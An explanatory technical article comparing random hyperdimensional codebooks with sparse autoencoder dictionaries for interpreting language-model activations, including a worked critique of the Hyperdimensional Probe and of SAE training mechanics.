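# Random Hyperdimensional Codebooks and Sparse Autoencoder Dictionaries for Reading Neural Network Activations

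## Two kinds of dictionary and where the random vectors are placed

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the long lists of numbers inside a neural network represent. One way is to compare them with a set of reference vectors. In vector symbolic architectures (VSAs), also called hyperdimensional computing, a designer draws the reference vectors at random and assigns each one to a known symbol in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their reference vectors from the network's numbers, and people name the vectors afterwards. VSAs go back to work on cognition and symbolic AI around 1990, while SAEs for language models date from about 2023. Both rely on the fact that a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

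### Activations, features and superposition

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. Each layer then computes an output from the vector at each position and adds it to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one input position. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, a residual stream activation has 2,304 numbers.

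The individual numbers in that list need not mean anything, because rotating the whole space, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look at directions, and they usually assume that each feature, a property of the input that the network represents (say, "this text is in French"), corresponds to a direction in activation space. If two features are present with strengths x_1 and x_2, and their directions are W_1 and W_2, the activation is x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives two kinds of reason for this assumption. The first is observational evidence, such as word vectors in which king − man + woman comes out near queen. The second is that linear maps make up the vast majority of a network's computation and handle directions most easily.

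Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form of this assumption (all features are directions) from a weak form (some are). They describe an experiment on a small model of the board game Othello in which the result depended heavily on the choice of feature. Linear classifiers detected black and white stones in the model's activations with only 62–75% accuracy, but detected "my stone" and "your stone" with 99% accuracy. The strong form also has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form almost certainly false for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate many human-interpretable features well. SAEs need at least the weak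 form, as does treating a real network's residual stream as a sum of codebook vectors.

If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, a network could hold only as many features as it has dimensions, which looks like far too few. According to the 2021 framework, the layers before layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of them have to communicate through it. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not exactly at right angles.

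Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. It represented more of them, at overlapping angles, when the features became rare. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

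*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest case, in which a single number, h = f_1 − f_2, stores two on-off features. A positive h means the first feature is on, a negative h means the second is, and zero means neither. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel and h is zero, just as when neither is on. If each feature is on independently for 1% of inputs, that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are, so rarity helps only if the decoder is nonlinear.

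### A dictionary learned from activations

Superposition suggests a way to read activations: find the directions, then say which of them are in use. A dictionary is a list of vectors d_1, …, d_m, its atoms, with a rule for writing each activation x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

x ≈ Σ_j z_j d_j, with most of the z_j equal to zero.

An SAE is a small network that learns both the atoms and the rule. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write out the standard version. The encoder computes the weights:

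z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix, b_enc a vector of offsets, and ReLU a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a latent, the unit that says how strongly one atom is in use. The decoder rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the atoms. Training adjusts all of these to minimise an average over many activations:

L = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

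The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The sum of the latents' values pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this second term relative to the first. Many newer SAEs cap the number of active latents instead of using this penalty. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 atoms, 32 for every dimension, and let between 80 and 320 latents be active on average, less than half a percent of the dictionary.

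Neither term in the loss depends on what the network does with x. The assumption is that an activation built from a few features has its shortest description in terms of those same features, so that a search for short descriptions finds the right atoms. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives this assumption some mathematical support. Its result applies when activations are exact sums of at most K atoms and the features occur in every combination. Any other dictionary that also describes every activation exactly, and that cannot be made smaller without lengthening its descriptions, then needs at least 2K atoms on some inputs. Real activations fit such sums only approximately, and a theorem about the best dictionary does not guarantee that training finds it.

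### A codebook of random vectors

In a VSA, by contrast, the designer first lists the symbols of interest and then draws a long random vector, called a hypervector, for each. In Multiply-Add-Permute, a common version that Ross Gayler introduced in 1998, the vectors are bipolar, meaning that each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability. *Cross-Layer Design of Vector-Symbolic Computing* (2025) gives 1,000 dimensions or more as typical.

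Setting each entry of a symbol's vector to +1 or −1 by coin toss is enough to make the vectors nearly orthogonal when they are long. The dot product of two such vectors with D entries is a sum of D terms, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, so it has mean 0 and standard deviation √D. Each vector has norm √D, so the cosine of the angle between them is the dot product divided by D, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√D. At D = 4096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, measured cosines of 0 ± 0.02 in a codebook of 2,996 words with D = 4096. By the same statistics, even the most similar of its roughly 4.5 million pairs should have a cosine of only about 0.08.

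These results don't depend on the entries being ±1. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the same formula for directions drawn uniformly from a sphere, which gives 0.036 at 768 dimensions. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) explains that the number of vectors that can be nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with D. A designer can therefore keep adding symbols without increasing D.

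Bundling adds vectors. For the sentence "dogs chase cats", leaving the verb aside, it gives **dogs** + **cats**. This sum has a cosine of about 0.7 with each of its two members and about 0 with any absent word, so it works as a set. It cannot record who chases whom, because "cats chase dogs" gives the same sum. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, raise the same problem against the view of neural network representations as sums of directions. In their example, adding three number vectors gives the same result for the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1.

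Binding solves it. In the bipolar scheme, binding means multiplying two vectors entry by entry (written ⊙). With four entries instead of thousands:

(+1, −1, −1, +1) ⊙ (+1, +1, −1, −1) = (+1, −1, +1, −1)

The product of two long random vectors resembles neither of them. Multiplying it by the first vector again gives back the second, since every entry squared is 1. That is unbinding. So the designer draws extra vectors for the roles in the sentence and stores

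s = **subject** ⊙ **dogs** + **object** ⊙ **cats**

To ask what the object is, multiply by **object**:

**object** ⊙ s = **cats** + (**object** ⊙ **subject** ⊙ **dogs**)

The bracketed part matches nothing in the codebook and acts as noise. Cleanup removes it by comparing the result with every codebook entry and returning the most similar one. With D = 4096, the dot product with **cats** is about 4096, give or take 64, while the dot product with any other word is about 0, give or take 90. The lookup is reliable here, though the margin shrinks as more pairs are added to the sum.

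The noise comes from keeping the vector short. Tensor product representations, an older relative of VSAs that Zhang and McCoy favour, bind a role to a filler by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. Unbinding is then exact as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others, but binding two vectors of D entries produces D² numbers.

The two fields' terms overlap confusingly. Kleyko and colleagues list "dictionary" and "codebook" as names for the same lookup list. In practice, a codebook differs from an SAE dictionary in when its vectors get their meaning. A codebook entry stands for its symbol before anyone has looked at an activation, while an SAE atom gets a description only after training, if at all.

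### Where the random vectors go

A fresh random vector has no meaning in Gemma-2-2B's activation space, because training did not draw the model's feature directions from a codebook. Comparing such a vector directly with activations yields very little information. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given activation has a standard deviation of 1/48, about 0.02, whatever the text. The best match among 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09. To read activations with random vectors, researchers have to connect the two, and they have done so in quite different ways.

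The most literal option is to use random vectors as the atoms. Korznikov and colleagues do this with a Frozen Decoder, an SAE whose atoms stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns which of them to add up to rebuild each activation. The method takes only randomness from VSAs, since the atoms have no assigned symbols and there is no binding or cleanup. One version draws the atoms uniformly from a sphere. Another draws them from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so these atoms depend on the data and already favour the directions in which activations vary most.

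Bronzini and colleagues keep the codebook in a separate space from the language model's activations. They give the model an unfinished analogy such as "Denmark:krone = Mexico:" and compress its residual stream, from the middle layer to the last, into one vector. A separate network with 55 to 71 million parameters then maps that vector to one with 4,096 entries. The training target is **denmark** ⊙ **krone** + **mexico** ⊙ **peso**, built from the random codebook. Unbinding the output with **mexico** and cleaning up the result should return **peso**. The codebook vectors are nearly orthogonal by design, which implies nothing about how the language model arranges its own features. Because the network trains on targets that contain the right answer, some of its output may come from what it learned in training rather than from the language model. Bronzini and colleagues test on differently worded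 inputs to limit this, but acknowledge that they could not directly measure how well their precautions work.

A codebook can also come from the model itself. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-2's token embeddings. Although these vectors are learned, they are nearly orthogonal, except for those of related tokens such as the variants of "the", and each already belongs to a token. The paper adds up embeddings to explain the weights of single neurons. For one neuron in the first layer, a sum that starts with "remarked", "commented", "complained" and "said" has a cosine of 0.63 with the input weights. The logit lens, an older technique, applies the same idea to activations. It multiplies an activation by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses at its last layer to score possible next tokens. In GPT-2, this is the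 transposed embedding matrix.

| Method | Where the vectors are | Fixed in advance | Learned in order to read activations | Source of a vector's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activation space | Number of atoms | Atoms and encoder | People inspect it after training |
| Random atoms | Activation space | Atoms | Encoder | People inspect it after training |
| Separate codebook | A space of its own | Codebook and binding rule | Map from activations to that space | The designer assigns a symbol |
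| The model's own vectors | Activation space | Token vectors, as the model's training left them | Nothing | The token it belongs to |

Much of the confusion in this area comes from applying a result from one row of the table to another. Korznikov and colleagues compare random atoms with a trained SAE to test whether learning the directions matters. Their comparison provides little evidence about whether a VSA probe works. Bronzini and colleagues compare their separate codebook with the logit lens, not with an SAE. Nobody seems to have evaluated a separate codebook and an SAE on the same activations with the same measures.

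### Three disputed questions

The oldest dispute is about interference, the error that overlap causes when someone reads one vector out of a sum. A designer can calculate beforehand how much random vectors will overlap, whereas the overlaps between learned atoms depend on the training data. Those overlaps might be large between related features, or small between features that often occur together. Whether random vectors or learned atoms cause less error depends on the decoder and how many vectors are in the sum, as the earlier example of two features in one number showed.

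In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, SAEs with parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of how well single latents pick out known concepts. Either random directions are almost as good as trained ones for reading a network, or high scores on the usual tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's features.

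Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest is that some decoder can predict the feature from the activation, and the highest is an account that correctly predicts what happens under new interventions. Retrieving **peso** from a residual stream supports a claim near the bottom of that scale. Showing that the model uses a particular direction to produce the word requires changing that direction and observing the output, whether the direction comes from a random codebook or a learned dictionary.

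## The case for a fixed codebook of random vectors

Most of the appeal of a fixed codebook is that it lets researchers answer a question they already had. A researcher who wants to know whether an activation contains the name of Mexico's currency puts **mexico** and **peso** in the codebook and looks for them. Retrieving **peso** proves little about how the model works, but it does answer the question. An SAE gives the same researcher dozens or hundreds of active latents, each of which needs a description, and perhaps none of them relates to currency. Bronzini and colleagues, whose Hyperdimensional Probe is the most direct use of a random codebook to read language models, describe the SAE's feature space as unbounded and count the work of naming and filtering its features among the SAE's main shortcomings.

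### What a list of named vectors offers

With a fixed codebook of random vectors, it is easy to calculate how often a match would occur by chance. Bronzini and colleagues count a concept as present when its cosine similarity exceeds 0.1. For random vectors with 4,096 entries, this threshold is more than six standard deviations above the mean, so noise would almost never cross it, even with 2,996 words to compare. There is no equally simple calculation for SAE latents.

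A codebook entry can also represent something that is not a single token. The logit lens returns only tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a researcher may have to accept "pes" as evidence of "peso". One of Bronzini and colleagues' codebooks has a single entry for the Black Sea. An entry could also stand for a part of speech or a kind of insult.

Binding then makes it possible to store and query structure. Bronzini and colleagues give the example of an abusive sentence that insults the reader and attacks the reader's group. They would encode it as **attack** ⊙ **insult** + **attack** ⊙ **identity**, and multiplying by **attack** recovers both kinds of attack at once. An ordinary classifier would need a separate output for every combination of interest. However, somebody has to label the sentences first, and Bronzini and colleagues accept that this takes human expertise.

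Some VSA researchers make larger claims. *The blessing of dimensionality*, a survey of the field, lists transparency and error tolerance among the advantages of hyperdimensional representations. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets the transformer as a sort of VSA. Attention moves information between positions, using queries and keys to determine which positions matter and values to carry the content. In this interpretation, queries and keys act as roles, values act as fillers, the attention weights perform an approximate unbinding, and the residual stream is a bundle. Experiments by Knittel and colleagues indicate that GPT-2 passes information between layers by bundling and binding nearly orthogonal vectors.

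If this is true of language models in general, VSAs are a natural notation for their activations. But the Hyperdimensional Probe doesn't depend on it. A trained network first translates the activations into VSA form, so the method could work equally well on a model that did nothing like binding.

That network needs labelled examples, and there is decent evidence that labels are worth having. Kantamneni et al. (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs on probing tasks, which involve detecting a known concept. They found no way of combining SAEs with simpler methods that consistently beat the simpler methods alone. Someone who already knows which concepts matter therefore seems to lose little by skipping the SAE. But the simpler methods didn't use hypervectors either, so this result supports naming concepts in advance but isn't evidence for or against using random vectors as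 the names.

### How the Hyperdimensional Probe works

Bronzini and colleagues built 114,099 analogies by combining word pairs from two public collections and adding some arithmetic examples. For each analogy, the probe uses the activations at the last colon, just before the missing word.

The probe first compresses the model's activations. In Llama 3.1-8B, the upper half of the model, layers 16 to 32, supplies 17 vectors. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts these into five groups of similar vectors, which consistently come from neighbouring layers. The probe averages each group and adds up the five averages. Neighbouring layers correlate at about 0.9, so this probably discards little information, and it saves a lot of computation. For the larger model OLMo-2, feeding in all 33 upper layers separately would have needed an encoder with 742 million parameters instead of 71 million.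 However, nobody can tell from the sum which layer a concept came from.

The encoder that follows is a small feedforward network. Its training target is the familiar sum of two bound pairs, reduced to signs:

y = sign(**denmark** ⊙ **krone** + **mexico** ⊙ **peso**)

They enlarge the corpus to 395,944 examples with tricks such as swapping keys and values, and train for 421 passes through the data on average. This takes about eight hours on one GPU for each language model.

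To read the output, the probe unbinds it with several candidates, which are words from the prompt or combinations of them. It then picks the candidate whose result most resembles a word from the prompt or the correct answer. In 80% of cases this was the key of the second pair, here **mexico**. A researcher would not have the correct answer outside a test, but using it to pick the candidate probably matters little, because noise rarely exceeds 0.1.

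### The example in numbers

The figures in this example follow from the paper's settings by simple counting, and Bronzini and colleagues do not report them. The two bound pairs, a = **denmark** ⊙ **krone** and b = **mexico** ⊙ **peso**, are each a string of 4,096 random signs. They agree in about 2,048 places, where their sum is +2 or −2, and disagree in the rest, where it is 0. The target keeps only the sign of each sum, so the zeros have to become +1 or −1 somehow.

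Suppose a coin toss decides each entry where the pairs disagree. Then y matches b in all 2,048 places where the pairs agree and in half of the rest, for 3,072 matches and 1,024 mismatches. Their cosine is (3,072 − 1,024) / 4,096 = 0.5. Multiplying y and b by **mexico** flips the same entries in both and turns b into **peso**, so the product of y and **mexico** has a cosine of 0.5 with **peso**.

For Llama 3.1, the encoder gets about 94% of the signs right. If the errors fall at random, they multiply the cosine by 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88, which reduces it to 0.44. Unrelated words score about 0, give or take 0.016, and the highest score among nearly 3,000 of them should be only 0.05 or 0.06, so **Peso** still ranks first by a wide margin. VSA researchers advertise this tolerance for errors.

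The 94% is less impressive than it looks. When Bronzini and colleagues scrambled the activations as a null test, the predictions still got 75% of the signs right, with a cosine of 0.50. Two unrelated strings of random signs would agree in only half their places. The null score is probably this high because the software turns every zero into −1, which makes three quarters of the target's entries −1. A network that outputs −1 everywhere would then score exactly 75% and 0.50. The outputs in the null test averaged −0.88, which is consistent with this explanation. The conversion doesn't harm retrieval, because y still matches b in 3,072 places.

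It does change what information the encoder needs to score well. y is −1 wherever a is −1, regardless of b, and equals b everywhere else. An encoder that reproduced **denmark** ⊙ **krone** perfectly but had no information about the second pair could not beat 75% either. Reaching 94% therefore requires information about **peso**, a word that does not appear in the prompt.

### Results on analogies and on free text

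For the main test, Bronzini and colleagues reworded the analogies in the form "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to" and ran the trained probe on six language models. The table gives the percentage of analogies for which each method found the missing word.

| Language model | Model's own next token | Logit lens | SAE, top 10 latents | SAE, top 100 latents | Hyperdimensional Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
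| GPT-2 medium | 27 | 30 | 6 | 40 | 69 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 37 | 41 | 21 | 86 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 35 | 47 | 60 | 93 | 89 |
| Phi-4 | 52 | 59 | 75 | 92 | 89 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 53 | 71 | 53 | 89 | 88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8 | 77 | 60 | 92 | 87 |
| Average | 35 | 54 | 46 | 82 | 83 |

The next-token column understates what the models can do. Llama 4 Scout answered with a blank space 76% of the time, but the right word was among its top five predictions for half of the analogies. The logit lens is a fairer comparison, and the probe beats it on every model, by 29 points on average. The probe returned nothing for 12% of analogies, compared with 30% for the logit lens.

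Earlier versions of the paper compared the probe only with the logit lens. The current version also compares it with SAEs trained on the same compressed activations, with four latents per input dimension. To name a latent, Bronzini and colleagues multiplied its atom by the model's unembedding matrix and took the ten highest-scoring tokens. The SAEs reconstructed the activations well, with an average cosine of 0.98, but the missing word appeared among the top 10 latents in only 46% of cases. With the top 100 latents, the figure rose to 82%, and the SAEs beat the probe on five of the six models.

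Both methods have now been tested on the same activations, but by hardly the same measure. The SAEs had the advantage of up to 1,000 guesses, from a hundred latents with ten tokens each, whereas the probe's score counts only its best match. The probe had the advantage of training on the right answers, while the SAEs trained without labels. Naming latents through the unembedding matrix may also put SAEs at a disadvantage, since a latent can have a clear meaning without promoting any particular word. Still, the comparison shows that a researcher with a short list of concepts gets much tidier output from the probe. About 43% of the SAE readings contained none of the four words in the analogy.

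The probe's success depended heavily on the kind of analogy. Bronzini and colleagues break down the empty readings for two models, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo-2:

| Kind of analogy | Empty readings, average of two models |
|---|---|
| Word formation (agree, agreement) | 1% |
| Verb forms and grammar (seeing, saw) | 2% |
| Factual knowledge (Euclid, Greek) | 5% |
| Semantic relations (Croatia, Croatian) | 7% |
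| Semantic hierarchies (limousine, car) | 35% |
| Mathematics (80, 160) | 90% |

They suggest that hierarchies and arithmetic require more abstract reasoning, and that analogies between numbers are rare in training data. But an empty reading means the probe found nothing, not even the example pair. Given "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", it failed to recover 80 and 160, which are in the prompt. This looks to me more like a failure to read numbers than evidence about whether the models can double them.

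A second experiment uses ordinary questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset built on Wikipedia. Its codebook contains nouns, verbs and adjectives from the questions and answers, and the training target is a plain sum such as **name** + **ship** + **napoleon**. The fit is much looser without fixed slots. For Llama 3.1, the cosine between output and target falls from 0.89 on analogies to 0.53 on SQuAD, compared with 0.24 for scrambled activations.

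Bronzini and colleagues use this version to study wrong answers. When asked what laboratories try to produce hydrogen from, Llama 3.1 answered "water and heat" instead of "solar energy and water". The probe found **hydrogen**, **produce**, **solar** and **water**, among other concepts, before the answer, but no longer found **hydrogen** afterwards. Across 10,000 questions, the similarity between the extracted concepts and the question fell by 4.8% during generation, and by 8.0% when the answer was wrong. They propose that the model's errors come from losing focus on the question. The correlation behind this is weak (0.2), and some decline is expected once the last token belongs to the answer. The experiment also doesn't use binding, so it cannot support the claim that querying by algebra is useful on free text.

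### Does the answer come from the model or from the encoder?

Since **peso** is not in the prompt, it could have come from either the language model or the encoder, and the output would be the same in both cases. The language model may have computed the answer, which the encoder then only translated. Or the activation may contain only "Mexico" and "a currency comes next", and the encoder may have added **peso** because **mexico** ⊙ **peso** was a target many times in its training.

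The second possibility is hard to dismiss, because the test reuses the training pairs. One of the two collections has 73,471 analogies in 33 domains, or about 2,200 per domain, which is roughly the number produced by combining each of 47 pairs with every other in both orders. Each pair would then complete about 46 analogies, and a random split that assigns 70% to training would put about 32 of them there, so any given pair is almost certain to appear in training. The rewording shows that the encoder can handle a sentence structure and a final token it never trained on, which is a real achievement, but it doesn't help separate the two sources.

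An encoder with over 50 million parameters also has ample room for a table of a few thousand word pairs. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, repeats a standard warning from the probing literature that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input.

Bronzini and colleagues argue that their design reduces this danger because the encoder learns to produce a hypervector rather than the word itself. I don't find this convincing. Each word has exactly one vector, and the steps from the output to the word are fixed arithmetic, so an encoder that has learned to produce the vector for **mexico** ⊙ **peso** has learned the association. The natural comparison is an encoder of the same size that scores all 2,996 words directly, which would show what the random vectors contribute beyond the labels.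 Bronzini and colleagues did not run this comparison because, they say, probes without VSAs would require a fundamentally different approach.

They ran two controls on Llama 3.1. Retrieval of the right word fell from 89% to 8% with scrambled activations, and to 10% with unbinding words unrelated to the input, so the output depends on both the activation and the right key. Both figures are still far above the 1 in 2,996 expected from blind guessing, which needs an explanation. But retrieval would also fall under these controls if the encoder had memorised the pairs, because it would still need the activation to identify the prompt as being about Mexico.

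Bronzini and colleagues also look for signs of memorisation in the probe's mistakes. Some words have different partners in different domains (Australia goes with Canberra in one and with English in another), and the probe returns a partner from the wrong domain in 2% of cases. Memorisation could be more common than this, because a correctly memorised pair counts as a success.

For the prompt "king is to queen as son is to", for example, the probe recovered "son" and "daughter" from OLMo-2. The logit lens found nothing on the list, and the SAE's strongest latents yielded "man", "human", "girl", "boy" and "gender". OLMo-2's own top predictions were a question mark and "father", and "daughter" ranked 37th. The model may have represented the answer without producing it, which is the kind of hidden knowledge the probe is meant to find. But the SAE's vaguer reading fits the model's behavior at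 least as well, and the SAE was never given the answer.

The results for GPT-2 raise the same doubt. GPT-2 is the weakest model in the set by most of these measures. The right word is among its top five predictions 55% of the time, and its logit lens score is 30%, yet the probe finds the word in 69% of cases. The arithmetic results, however, count somewhat against pure memorisation. The enlarged corpus has about as many doubling problems (2,918) as currency analogies (2,983), so an encoder that had only memorised its training pairs might have done well on both. But it would first have had to recognise the numbers, which it apparently couldn't do.

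### Tests that could separate the two

The usual remedy for this problem is the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, researchers assign random labels to the inputs, train a probe on them, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity. In Hewitt and Liang's version, each word keeps the same random label throughout, so a probe that memorises well will do well on the control and have low selectivity.

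For the Hyperdimensional Probe, this test would pair Mexico with an arbitrary word, say **umbrella**, and train a new encoder on **mexico** ⊙ **umbrella** with the same prompts as before. A random codebook suits this test because the vector for **umbrella** is no harder to produce than the one for **peso**. If the new encoder returned **umbrella** from the reworded prompts 80% of the time, finding **peso** at a similar rate would be no evidence that the language model had supplied it. If it returned **umbrella** only 10% of the time, the case for the probe would be strong. Bronzini and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang for their own controls, but those controls scramble the activations or the unbinding words and leave the pairs intact.

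Shuffling the labels anew for every example would not show how much an encoder would memorise if it could, because it leaves no stable pairs to memorise. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used this simpler control on probes for a three-way classification, and accuracy fell from between 0.69 and 0.91 to chance (0.33), which is reassuring about those probes.

I expect the umbrella test to produce a fairly high score. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a linear probe can easily read word identity from the residual stream. In two of its tasks on grammatical links between words, probes learned arbitrary labels tied to each word better than the true labels, so selectivity was negative. The Hyperdimensional Probe reads only the last token, where the identity of an earlier word may be less clear, but "Mexico" comes just before the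 final colon.

The other remedy is to test the probe on material it could not have memorised. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, trains and tests its probes on different words, so memorising the training words does not help at test time. The Hyperdimensional Probe cannot copy this design directly. Its vectors are arbitrary, so an encoder that has never seen **peso** in training cannot produce the vector for it. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that the probe cannot extract concepts it has never encountered.

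A test could still hold out pairs while keeping the words. For example, one could train the encoder on Argentina with "peso" and on Mexico with its capital, then ask for Mexico's currency, which is also the peso. An encoder that relied on a table of pairs would fail, while one that translates whatever the model has computed should succeed. Failure would be harder to interpret than success, because the encoder might have trouble with new combinations of familiar concepts even though it is nonlinear. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* finds that linear probes and SAEs fail on such combinations, even in settings where classical sparse coding methods can recover the underlying factors.

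A more radical solution is to avoid training on word pairs altogether. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) adds up the weight matrices of attention heads in Llama-2-7b that copy the meaning of earlier words, then multiplies activations by the sum. Analogies then work by adding and subtracting vectors in the resulting space. The matrix comes from the model's own weights, so it can't contain answers learned from a training set of analogies. However, this method has no codebook, so it loses the fixed names and calculable noise that a codebook provides.

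Even if an encoder passed all these tests, the language model might not use what the probe reads. Bronzini and colleagues concede that their map runs in only one direction, which rules out causal validation, although they have begun to try a two-way version. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) goes further on similar material, with relations such as synonymy and hypernymy (the relation of "car" to "limousine"). It uses SAE latents to choose which parts of the activations to replace, then measures whether the signal a probe picks up changes. The signal changed reliably on Llama 3.1, but the changes were weak or unstable on smaller models.

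The same experiments showed that models encode hypernymy redundantly, which makes it hard to suppress. This is a further reason not to treat the Hyperdimensional Probe's empty readings on hierarchies as gaps in what a model represents. The one-way form of the probe can't be used to test whether they are gaps, because deleting **peso** from the encoder's output changes nothing in the language model.

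## The case for learning the dictionary from activations

Unlike the Hyperdimensional Probe's codebook vectors, SAE atoms lie in the language model's activation space, so a researcher can add an atom to the residual stream or subtract it and see how the output changes.

Training determines a network's feature directions, and a run from a different random start could have given the same feature a different direction. Researchers therefore have to estimate these directions from activations. A probe trained on labelled examples also does this, and usually does it better for concepts that somebody has already named. Shi and colleagues review a comparison by Wu and colleagues on 500 concepts, in which five supervised methods detected the concepts more accurately than SAE latents did. The case for SAEs is therefore strongest for concepts that nobody has named in advance.

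### How training moves an atom

The researcher first runs a large sample of text through the language model and records each token's activation at one layer. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes a small SAE with 4,096 latents, an average of 64 of them active per token, trained on batches of 2,048 tokens from a collection of chat conversations. An SAE can only learn directions that appear in its sample. Shi and colleagues describe work by Makelov and colleagues in which SAEs trained on one narrow task performed almost as well as a dictionary built from labels for that task. SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test, though they received less tuning.

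Once the SAE has rebuilt an activation x as x̂, the residual r = x − x̂ is the part that the sum of atoms missed. With the latents held fixed, the gradient of the squared error with respect to atom d_j is −2 z_j r, so one step of gradient descent with step size η changes the atom by

Δd_j = 2η z_j r

The more strongly an atom's latent fired, the further the atom turns toward the missing part. An atom whose latent is zero doesn't move. The encoder changes in the same step. The following example simplifies this by having the encoder copy the atom, so z is the dot product of the atom and the activation.

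Suppose activations have two dimensions and one feature recurs at an angle of 0°, so x = (1, 0). An atom of length 1 starts at a random angle, say 60°, which makes it (0.50, 0.87). Its latent is 0.50, the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), and the residual is (0.75, −0.43). With 2η = 0.5, the update moves the atom to (0.69, 0.76), which is at an angle of 48°, and the atom is then rescaled to length 1. The next steps take it to 34°, 21°, 11°, 6° and 3°, and each step after that roughly halves the remaining angle.

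An atom that starts at 120° has a dot product of −0.50 with the same input. ReLU turns this into zero, so the atom, called a dead latent, stays where it is however often the feature recurs.

If a second feature at 90° occurs equally often, but never together with the first, a single atom at 60° fires on both. The two pulls cancel, so on average the atom stays at 60°. Two atoms that start at 20° and 60° can learn one feature each if only the stronger latent may fire. The input at 0° gives latents of 0.94 and 0.50, so only the first atom moves. The input at 90° gives 0.34 and 0.87, so only the second moves. They end up at 0° and 90°. Without the sparsity rule, two atoms at almost any pair of angles could rebuild both inputs perfectly (if negative weights were allowed), so reconstruction error alone would not move them.

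The example is easy because the features never occur together. If they often did, the input at 45° would pull atoms away from the feature directions. Atoms that mix features in this way are a known problem when the limit on active latents is too low.

### Which latents may fire

The standard SAE's penalty on the sum of its latents, known as L1, makes it underestimate feature strengths. If an atom points exactly along a feature of strength s, training chooses the latent's value z to minimise (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 reads as 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.1 disappears. The Gated SAE avoids this by computing separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and applying the penalty only to the first computation. According to Shi and colleagues, it needs about half as many active latents as the standard SAE for the same accuracy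 at many sites. Most of the improvement came from better directions, and human raters found its latents about as interpretable as the standard SAE's.

Other variants choose which latents to keep by their size. Suppose the encoder produces values of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 on a content-rich word, and 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on a comma. TopK with K = 2 keeps the two largest values for each token. BatchTopK keeps an average of K values per token across the batch, so if these two tokens were the batch, it would keep the four largest of all eight values, three from the word and one from the comma. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. With every threshold at 0.3, it would keep the same four values without comparing tokens.

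Under any of these rules, an atom that is never active gets no gradient from reconstruction. In very wide SAEs, 90% of the dictionary can be dead in this way. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI started the encoder as a copy of the decoder, as in the example above, and trained the dead latents on the reconstruction error left by the live ones. That reduced the dead share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4.

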